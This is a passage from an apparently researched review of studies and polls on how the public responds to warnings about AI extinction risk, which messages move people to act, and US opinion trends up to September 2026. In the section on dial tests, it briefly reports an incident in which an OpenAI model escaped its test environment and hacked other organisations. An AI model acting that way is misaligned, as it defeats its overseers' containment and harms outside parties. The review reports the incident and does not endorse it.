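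The paper's title says flatly that existential risk narratives "do not distract". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was more careful, saying only that debate about distant dangers need not make people less watchful about current ones. That claim fits the evidence better, because ratings can miss some kinds of distraction. A participant can rate every danger highly, but parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money. Hoes and Gilardi did collect rankings in their first two studies, but they base their main argument on the ratings.

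Distraction could also happen without changing how anyone reacts to a warning. A newspaper story about extinction may take the place of one about biased hiring software, so readers don't learn what the second story would have taught them. An experiment that compares extinction headlines with no headlines cannot detect this loss, and news archives and funding records are better evidence. The experiments do count against the simpler claim that people who hear about extinction stop worrying about everything else.

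### How far a warning moves people

A smaller experiment found stronger reactions to a whole article than Hoes and Gilardi found to headlines. A master's student at Oxford ran it and posted the results under the name Johanna on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many users worry about AI risk. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the danger, one stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

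The frightening article raised the perceived level of existential risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers chose "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and its readers were a third as likely as the control group to choose "extremely low". It also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant difference between them.

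The student acknowledged that "I tested too many things without robust hypotheses". The earlier calculation about false alarms applies more strongly here because this study made no comparable adjustment. It also used only one article per mood, so some other feature of the text could explain why one did better. For instance, readers found the frightening article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear. Lightspeed Grants, a funding programme, helped pay for the participants.

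Katja Grace and Nathan Young found a much weaker effect in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. They had written up a set of arguments for AI risk on the group's website. For the study, they asked members of the American public how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity's extinction or severe disempowerment, showed each person one argument, and asked again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3%.

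One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. Grace and Young introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but wrote only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. It ranked third worst at raising participants' estimates of the risk, but third best in their ratings of how compelling the arguments were. Some participants were evidently responding to the label, or to the experience of being shown an argument, more than to its content. In another case, a participant rated an argument four out of five for persuasiveness and then cut their estimate of catastrophe from 26% to zero.

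An earlier, smaller round had gone into reverse. There, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them and 12 stayed put. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates drifted upwards overall. This is awkward for anyone who wants to predict the effect of a campaign from an experiment, because in public life opponents answer back. (The counterarguments in the poll had no replies, however, and a campaigner would presumably supply some.)

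The least effective argument was that experts are worried, which campaigns use constantly. A reader of the post suggested that this argument may have lowered many participants' estimates because it gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. Participants' own first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. If so, quoting such a figure may reassure people who already thought the risk was higher.

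Grace and Young call their poll "small and scrappy", and its results depended on how people entered their answers. Participants gave much lower estimates when they picked from buttons showing ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider. Someone who says 20% may mean little more than "it could happen". A change in people's answers is therefore easier to interpret when a control group answers in the same format.

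People may also become alarmed about AI without hearing a campaigner's warning. The preprint *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* reports that learning about social networks where AI agents talk only to each other made people, especially heavy AI users, more likely to see AI as an existential threat. Such networks already exist, so ordinary news about AI products can both reinforce a campaign's messages and compete with them.

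### The first studies of news and videos

Campaigners were testing their material before the pause letter. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults for the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that wants the public to know about threats to humanity. She was a researcher at the group, and Otto (2023) described her results in *Paper Summary* in March 2023. Participants each read one news article or watched one video, and estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century both before and after. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos worked better than articles.

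There was no control group, so nobody knows how the estimates would have changed if participants had read about something else. People who answer a question, watch a film about it and then answer the same question again can usually guess what the researcher hopes to find. The researchers also counted "awareness" as increased whenever someone placed AI higher on a list of possible causes of extinction or newly mentioned it. By that measure, awareness increased in 40% of participants on average, but movement in the other direction was counted as no effect. In the AI Impacts poll, 15% of people moved down, which suggests how much of this kind of change could be noise.

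In April 2023 the group tested seven more items on 350 Americans. The Existential Risk Observatory reported that concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, depending on the item. An article by Yudkowsky in Time raised the average estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points, the most of any item, and another Time article raised it by about 4. Items from outlets that participants trusted tended to have larger effects. These rankings are suggestive at most, because only 50 people saw each item and no random assignment between items was reported.

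Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, later ran a pilot in which 100 Americans each read one of four short explanations of the risk. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned. There was no control group that read something else. Wilson also asked people how the reading had affected them instead of measuring their concern before and after, so some may have reported more concern out of politeness. Twenty of the participants were friends and family. Wilson assigned the four texts at random, but the differences between their effects were too small to distinguish from chance.

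These early studies suggest that warnings can produce an immediate reaction, and the randomised experiments confirm this. However, the larger figures from the early studies are poor estimates of how strong the reaction is.

### Newcomers and experts

A warning might also affect some people more than others. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments collected from colleagues and others. The last 13 minutes were for the audience.

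Before and after, people chose one of seven ranges for the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 54 chose the same range twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The change varied sharply with how much people said they had already heard.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
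|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | none | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | none | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining participant had heard nothing. Familiarity made no significant difference to people's initial estimates, but by the end, those who knew least tended to give the highest ones. Campaigners can take this as a sign that the argument works on people who are new to it, as most of the public is. A critic can also say that it works best on people who don't yet know the objections. The survey results don't show which reading is right, and the self-described experts' answers don't help settle it, since only two of the ten changed theirs.

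Confidence rose too, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those who had heard only a little. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had gained clarity. They may be right, but an hour with a persuasive speaker can also make people feel surer of a subject without making them better at judging it. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but it had little room to grow.

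The design leaves several explanations for the rise open. There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to come to an event with an alarming title. Their estimates on arrival were already far higher than those in most surveys of AI researchers. Of about 180 people present, half did not complete both surveys, including 40 who answered only the one before the talk. If bored or annoyed people were more likely to drop out, the measured rise is too large. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report more worry after hearing the case for it, though the poll was anonymous. They also waited until the end to ask how familiar people had been with the subject beforehand, and someone who had just learned a lot might underestimate how much they had known.

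Both authors were on the stage, and one of them runs an organisation that campaigns to stop AI development. The paper reports that the data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upwards than if moves up and down were equally likely. That is strong evidence of a shift in that room, but it doesn't show whether the arguments or the social setting caused it.

Better-controlled experiments on other dangers give some support to the pattern that newcomers' views shift more. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to write, with an AI system's help, a story in which a distant policy problem disrupted their own lives. Others read an expert's story or used the same system to write about something unrelated. In the science funding experiment, with 1,007 participants, the personal story shifted the attitudes of people unfamiliar with the subject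 by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers vary) more than the expert's story did. Among people who knew the subject better, the difference was close to zero. In a second experiment, on cyberattacks against satellites, newcomers' attitudes again tended to shift more, though the difference was less consistent.

Those experiments also show that concern about a problem can be only loosely connected to views on policy. Writing the story made both problems feel closer to people's own lives by almost the same amount. But it increased support for action on satellites substantially and for science funding only slightly, possibly because opinions on satellites are less polarised. If AI becomes a party issue, a campaign might still make people feel the danger but change fewer minds about what to do.

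### Weeks, months and years

None of these studies of extinction warnings reports following up with participants weeks or months later. The Existential Risk Observatory suggested, based on earlier research, that about half of such an effect tends to last, but did not test this. More recent studies of persuasion on other topics did include follow-ups. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 2,782 people rated their attitudes again five to ten months after a conversation with an AI or human persuader. The AI persuaders' effect had fallen to 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

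If a warning faded at the same rate as an argument about a familiar political question, the rise of 6.8 percentage points in the American and Dutch study, taken at face value, would shrink to under 3 points after one month and about 1 point after ten months. The comparison is rough, because the original rise may be inflated and a warning about an unfamiliar danger might last longer. News of a real accident could also revive the effect. Even so, a group that counts how many people feel more worried just after a video learns little about how many will still feel that way at an election.

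People can accept that a danger is grave without wanting to do anything about it. In a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, existential risk came last among the themes that might motivate people. Hoes and Gilardi gave participants in their early studies a petition on responsible AI development to support or sign, but they report no results for it in their main text. The Oxford student found that readers of the frightening and the hopeful articles were somewhat more inclined to seek information and start conversations about the risk, but these were only intentions, and the effects were small.

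Campaigns rely on repetition, which a single session cannot reproduce. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared a one-off conversation with prolonged exposure in ordinary life. When a chatbot openly argued with people during a survey, it shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations. Eight weeks of covert persuasion outside the survey had an effect equivalent to a change of about one percentage point in a vote, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two conditions differed in more than duration, since only the people in the survey had been asked to attend to the subject. A campaign's audience is usually more like the people in the field, for example when they scroll past a paid video.

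The experiments may also understate what campaigns have done. By February 2024, anyone who followed the news had seen almost a year of extinction headlines, including those about the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. Hoes and Gilardi's control group had not read the five headlines, but many of its members had surely read others like them. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a little more warning on people who have already had some. If the first few warnings have most of the effect, the measured effect will be small even if the total is large. Years of predictions might also have hardened people against the message before the study began.

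An organisation with an advertising budget could distinguish between these possibilities better than a university can. ControlAI, for example, could randomly choose which towns see its videos first, then survey people in every town every few months without mentioning the campaign. Towns that had not yet been shown the videos would serve as the control group. The surveys could ask about extinction, immediate harms and how people intend to vote.

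## Tests of which messages move people to act

Because worry does not always lead to action, several groups have compared messages about AI to see which would prompt people to sign a petition or write to a politician. Extinction ranked last in both tests that compared it with other harms. Campaigners disagree about what to conclude, partly because most of the evidence is about what people say they would do.

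### Eighteen slogans

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They had written 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the best and the worst. The paper describes this choice both as which message people found most compelling and as which would make them most likely to act, for instance by contacting a representative.

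Researchers call the method maximum difference scaling. It prevents people from rating every message as very important. Suppose a message appears 200 times, and people pick it as best 70 times and as worst 30 times. In the simplest form of scoring, its score is (70 − 30)/200 = 0.20. With 1,063 people answering 15 questions, each message appeared about 3,500 times, so random error should be small.

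The scores are relative, however. Every question produces one best message and one worst, so the scores average about zero even if all 18 messages are excellent or all are useless. The message in last place may still move some people, even though they preferred the others. The scores also don't show how divisive a message is. A message picked as best 40 times out of 200 and never as worst would also get 0.20, though it was picked as best far less often than the message picked 70 times. A mass campaign might want the inoffensive message, but a group looking for a few hundred committed volunteers might do better with the divisive one.

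Trippenbach and colleagues compared six themes. Jobs did best, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk did worst. The researchers write in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their own breakdown it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

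Three slogans cover only a few of the ways to talk about a subject. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which was zero without it. Better-written messages about extinction might also have scored higher, though probably not high enough to rank first. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which was already arguing for concrete messages, and another works for the communications agency Blue State.

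Although the jobs theme tested well, it may not move people to political action, such as signing a petition. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology, but concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these ideas applies to AI. The message test varied the theme and style of the messages, so it can show that messages about extinction did badly but not why, though the rest of the ranking offers some hints.

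The claim that reminders of death make people defensive comes from terror management theory. If such defensiveness were the main obstacle, slogans about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too, but they did better than slogans about inequality and mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with making the public care more about the issue. They explain this exception by noting that its viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. But if that made the difference, the obstacle for AI is that people can't picture the danger, and defensiveness about death adds little to the explanation.

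The test gives no evidence for or against the idea that people dismiss the message because they underestimate exponential growth. To test that idea, researchers would have to compare an extinction message that relies on rapid growth with one that does not.

Jobs and children may have done better because no one has personal experience of an AI takeover. This explains the middle of the ranking less well, because many people have first-hand experience of mental illness and inequality, while very few have encountered a weapon of mass destruction. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security at the time of the survey raised the scores for weapons.

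A simpler explanation is that many participants did not believe AI would cause extinction. People who think a danger is imaginary have no reason to contact a politician about it, regardless of how they feel about death or how well they understand mathematics.

### What people choose and what they do

Campaigners who rely on what people say would motivate them can choose the wrong message. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial with the British branch of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, covering more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. People told the researchers that a gentle, polite climate message would motivate them. But in the trial, urgent instructions combined with pictures of climate damage got the strongest response, Shreedhar explains in the London School of Economics' *How climate movements can use social media*.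 Clicking on an advertisement takes far less commitment than attending a meeting, but it does show how people behave when they don't think they are being asked their opinion.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, asked for $52,750 to test which messages about AI move people to act. Its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, proposed randomly assigning people to read about different harms, then measuring what they intended to do and whether they signed a petition or joined a group. The lab's other funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion.

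The trial took place in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology founder, reports the results as an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are positions on a scale, not percentages of readers who would act. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines the readers of every text, so it does not show which harm moved them to sign.

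The lab's result is harder to dismiss than the slogan contest's, because participants spent time reading about one harm instead of choosing between one-line messages. A one-line format may put extinction at a disadvantage, since it needs more explanation than redundancy does, but extinction still came last in the lab's test. However, the post is a second-hand account and not always reliable. It attributes to Trippenbach and colleagues the idea that extinction fails because a story needs someone to rescue, whereas their paper is about a lack of personal experience.

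The results of the two tests agree less on which theme should replace extinction. Environmental damage won easily in Britain but was not among the six American themes, while children, who did well in America, were not scored separately in the British index. The post's author argues that adding children to the relationship theme would raise its score substantially, but this is a guess. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. But the lab randomly assigned texts, not emotions, so people already inclined to protest may simply have been quicker to get angry.

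Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and counted signatures on the petition site Change.org. They found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on the labour market, yet they write that AI had not strongly polarised politics in advanced democracies.

### Company heads and an escaped model

Campaigners often quote the people who build AI, on the theory that their warnings are hard to ignore. Engagious, an American firm that tests political messages, tested this approach in the summer of 2026. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, showing researchers which sentences gain or lose their support. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and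 liberal women.

In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as evidence of catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals.

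People have an obvious reason to discount a warning from someone with a product to sell. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the technology is. But if conservatives reasoned this way, it is unclear why liberals did not. The AI Impacts poll had already found that an appeal to worried experts was the least effective of its arguments, so warnings from people other than company heads may also be weak.

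The improvement between rounds is limited evidence that changing the source of the warning helped, because Engagious did not randomly assign people to the scripts. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which tested much better. The participants and the news also differed between rounds. The summary omits the group sizes, the scores and who commissioned the work. Focus groups are usually small, and people in them hear each other's reactions.

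Engagious also tested a script in the voice of imaginary opponents, which made many promises about health, food and economic growth. Participants did not believe much of it. This is weak evidence of how the safety message would fare against a real industry campaign, because the writers of a real campaign would be trying to win.

In July, participants already supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, which suggests that campaigns have less need to invoke catastrophe to win support. The policies included government testing, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch" at every company and stronger export controls on chips. Conservatives preferred such specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits America set itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement.

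### Why people reject the extinction statement

Another way to improve a message is to ask people who reject it for their reasons. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which puts extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* put the statement to 1,101 new participants and sorted the written explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories. An explanation could fall into more than one category.

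| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | A typical comment, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Climate change will kill us much sooner |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Governments misusing AI are the greater danger |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take dictation reliably |
| People will stay in control | 8.8% | AI only does what people program it to do |
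| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | We should embrace it |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | Without emotions, it has no reason to take over |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% | These people watch too many films |

The most common objection to the statement is partly a reaction to its wording. The comparison with nuclear war was meant to show how serious the danger is, but many people answered that AI is nowhere near as bad. Someone who says this might still support strict rules for AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons could provoke a backlash, and recommends testing versions of the statement with and without them.

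This reason was given by 43.3% of younger participants and 27.8% of older ones, perhaps because more of the younger group put climate change first. Britons also put climate change ahead of AI when Rethink Priorities (2024) asked them to name the three most likely causes of human extinction within a century. Climate change appeared in 58% of their answers and AI in 9%.

The explanations came from an unrepresentative online sample, and people do not always know why they hold an opinion. Rethink Priorities warns that people whose stated objection has been answered may find another. The answers are also from 2023, when AI was much less capable, and the remark about Siri is now outdated. Still, they suggest why the escape story worked for Engagious. A story about a model breaking out of a test addresses the objections that AI is not yet dangerous and that it can only follow orders, though not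 the objection that climate change matters more.

### Whether to say it first

*AI in on the march*, a Social Change Lab report (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), describes a movement divided between people who work on immediate harms and people who work on extinction risk. Even those who fear extinction most disagree about whether their messages should lead with it.

Trippenbach and colleagues would begin with jobs and children. They expect public anger about harms such as a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide to produce safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which they think regulators could later apply to catastrophic risks. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into one agenda. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act. A campaign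 after the death of one girl, Molly Russell, led to a system of online regulation that ministers keep extending.

A precedent shows that this can happen but doesn't show how often it does. A member of Social Change Lab wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that protests over particular AI harms had stayed scattered and local and had not joined into anything like the climate movement. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign could end with age limits for chatbots. Even if the audits are introduced, they are closer to what a conditional pause needs than to a superintelligence ban.

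Politicians who emphasize jobs when they talk about AI also tend to offer policies about jobs. Greg Casar, a left-wing Democrat in Congress, told Transformer (*A secret AI framework won’t work*) that voters mainly ask whether AI will ruin their economic future or their children's. He was announcing a plan to keep Americans in work if AI replaces many of them, which would not require anyone to slow AI down. Similarly, the Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* compared American voters' reactions to rival statements, and the two with the highest net agreement presented AI as a threat to workers that serves a rich elite. People who agree with those statements could be content with higher taxes on AI companies.

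ControlAI insists on talking about extinction alone because it fears this outcome. There is also a moral argument for speaking plainly. In November 2026, MIRI launched an advertising campaign about extinction, with a video intended for cinemas and outdoor advertising in New York. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) quotes MIRI's chief executive as saying the aim was that people "can see what they're being signed up for" and refuse. By the same reasoning, an organisation that wants a superintelligence ban should not recruit people with a petition about chatbots and let them discover the larger aim later. If they felt deceived, they might stop trusting the organisation about extinction too. None of the tests above measured this effect on trust.

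However, a plainly worded message can still fail to explain the risk. The writer who posts as rcc welcomed MIRI's campaign but complained that the video never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, and so teaches nothing to viewers, who already agree that extinction is bad. Another user, Caleb Biddulph, replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea. Wilson's pilot included a three-minute text that does explain superintelligence. Of those who read it, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophe, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These percentages are very rough because only about a quarter of the participants read that text.

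Campaigners can lead with jobs without hiding their fear of extinction, which resolves part of the dispute. Engagious recommends starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moving on to the escaped model, and only then raising the possibility that AI by itself might threaten humanity. A speaker can follow that order without concealing anything, but it works less well for a poster or short video, where people may take in only the first sentence. The audience also matters. The LessWrong post argues for keeping extinction out of the opening line, but praises ControlAI for opening with it when addressing British parliamentarians.

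The choice of message also depends on what a campaign demands. The Engagious groups suggest that a campaign for testing and incident reports may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause a catastrophe. Winning support for a ban is harder. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 63% preferred an outright ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but 66% preferred mandatory standards to a ban. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and its survey made people choose between two options at a time. Even so, a campaign for a ban has to explain why standards would not be enough. Campaigners can try to do that by arguing that AI could cause extinction, but not by warning about layoffs.

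Wiblin (2026) thinks persuasion is no longer the main problem. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, he argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want more careful AI development but don't yet see the issue as extremely important. A participant in a message test can pick the best of four slogans about AI without caring much about any of them.

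## Polls and records of public attention since 2023

YouGov asked Americans about AI and human extinction within two weeks of the March 2023 pause letter. Several pollsters have since repeated their questions about AI, and their results can show whether worry has grown along with the campaigns. However, wording can make two polls from the same month differ by more than 20 points, so a trend means little unless pollsters asked the same question each time.

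### The repeated questions

Four American series are long enough to be useful. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov asked again that November and in two months of 2025 (YouGov, 2025). A survey of 1,110 adults in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* used the same wording in late 2024.

The Pew Research Center asks every year whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) compiles the answers. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, and *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports the latest results. Quinnipiac University asks the same about people's day-to-day lives. Its two 2026 results appear in *More than half of US says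 AI likely to harm them* (The Star, 2026) and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

| Pollster | Answer | Share of American adults |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov's question | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
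| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |

In the three series that go back to 2023, Americans overall were no more worried at the last reading in the table than in 2023. Concern about extinction fell by 10 points while the campaigns were getting organised, then regained most of the loss. But 2023 is a high starting point, because Pew's figure had jumped by 14 points since the year before, and the YouGov and Gallup series may have begun just after a similar jump.

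Some of the smaller movements could be due to chance. The fall from 46% to 36% is too large for that, but the rise from 37% to 43% in spring 2025 is borderline. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for its June poll. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference is about 5.7 points (4 times the square root of 2), just under the 6-point rise.

By September 2026 the national average had become a poor guide to concern about extinction, because liberals and conservatives had diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called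 the risks of AI very serious. This looks like the polarisation that Kasperson and colleagues' framework predicts, at least in how worried people are.

Support for regulation did not divide in the same way earlier that year. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a survey from February and March with one from June and July. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. Those changes are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't suggest that the gap between the parties was widening.

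Pew's overall figure stayed flat, but age groups moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Among Gallup's respondents under 30, the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026.

### How much the wording matters

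Differences by age show that Pew's and YouGov's questions measure different worries. In Pew's 2023 survey, 61% of people over 65 were wary of AI, compared with 42% of those under 30. In a second YouGov poll that April, 60% of young people were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of old people. A campaigner who cites growing unease about AI in daily life as evidence of growing fear of extinction confuses two different attitudes.

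YouGov ran that second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, because critics thought the first had pushed people towards alarm. In the first, the extinction question directly followed one that quoted the pause letter's "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore moved the pause question later, let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race, and listed eight other possible causes of extinction. The result was again 46%, so the order of the questions can't explain the high figure.

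Several of the other eight causes worried more people than the 46% who were concerned about AI. About two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and the same proportion about world war. A pandemic and climate change also ranked above AI. An alien invasion ranked last, at 25%. Before listing any causes, YouGov had asked about the human race ending from any cause, and only 43% expressed concern. That figure should logically be at least as high as the figure for AI alone. YouGov concluded that naming a cause makes people more likely to say it concerns them.

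The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that someone expects the event or only that they think it would be terrible. When Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 Americans on 14 April 2023 to check and extend YouGov's results, it asked about likelihood instead. It estimated that 9% thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. It also estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI. An advocate could therefore have cited polls from that fortnight to report that nearly half of Americans feared extinction by AI, while a sceptic could have cited them to report that nearly three-quarters hardly worried about AI.

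Offering a middle option can have just as strong an effect. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026. That is one reason only 39% chose "more harm" in its survey, while over half did in Quinnipiac's. But the people who took a side were far more negative in Gallup's survey, where 39% chose more harm and 9% more good, than in Quinnipiac's September poll, where the figures were 53% and 34%. Which poll shows more hostility to AI therefore depends on how one counts people who didn't take a side.

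Campaign groups can also build a condition into a poll question. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone could agree with this without being worried, because they expect governments to impose those safeguards. Small changes to what a question is about also matter. In early 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That question wasn't specifically about AI, so the figure doesn't belong in the series on AI.

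Support for a pause varies even more than worry does, mostly because of what pollsters offer as the alternative.

| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | Support or oppose a six-month pause, after a description of the open letter | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | The same words | 61% support, 19% oppose |
| | The same choice, with the critics' reply to the letter added | 60% support, 20% oppose |
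| | The same choice, without mentioning the letter | 57% support, 22% oppose |
| Politico, September 2026 | AI is "good enough", so pause, or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |

YouGov assigned the last three of its wordings at random and found little difference between them, but with about 330 people per wording, it could have missed a difference of several points. Support for the wording used in both polls was 8 points lower in the second poll than in the first, which ran closer to the letter's publication and asked the question at a different point in the survey.

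Neither 2026 poll asked YouGov's question, so the table does not show that support for a pause has more than halved since 2023. Politico's respondents had to weigh a pause against AI's benefits, and Quinnipiac's could choose to slow development without stopping it. Many people who would support a pause in a yes-or-no question presumably chose that milder option. The Quinnipiac result is good news for anyone who wants development to slow, since 77% chose to slow or stop it, but less good for PauseAI, whose demand most respondents did not choose. The poll does not directly measure support for a superintelligence ban, because neither option was about forbidding a particular kind of AI.

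### The alarm of September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea. Pollsters were asking the public about it within days.

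The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Together these groups make up 63%, the "about two-thirds" in the headlines. Landymore's "terrified" majority depends on the moderate group, who picked the middle of the scale, because the other two groups total 37%.

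Quinnipiac found a still higher figure at the end of the month, with 73% of adults concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. "Could potentially threaten" is easier to agree with than "will cause the end of", and a person might accept it while thinking extinction very unlikely. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Human misuse worried 52% more, and autonomous agents 33%. Campaigns that focus on loss of control therefore stress what most of the public regards as the lesser danger.

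On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development, not stop it.

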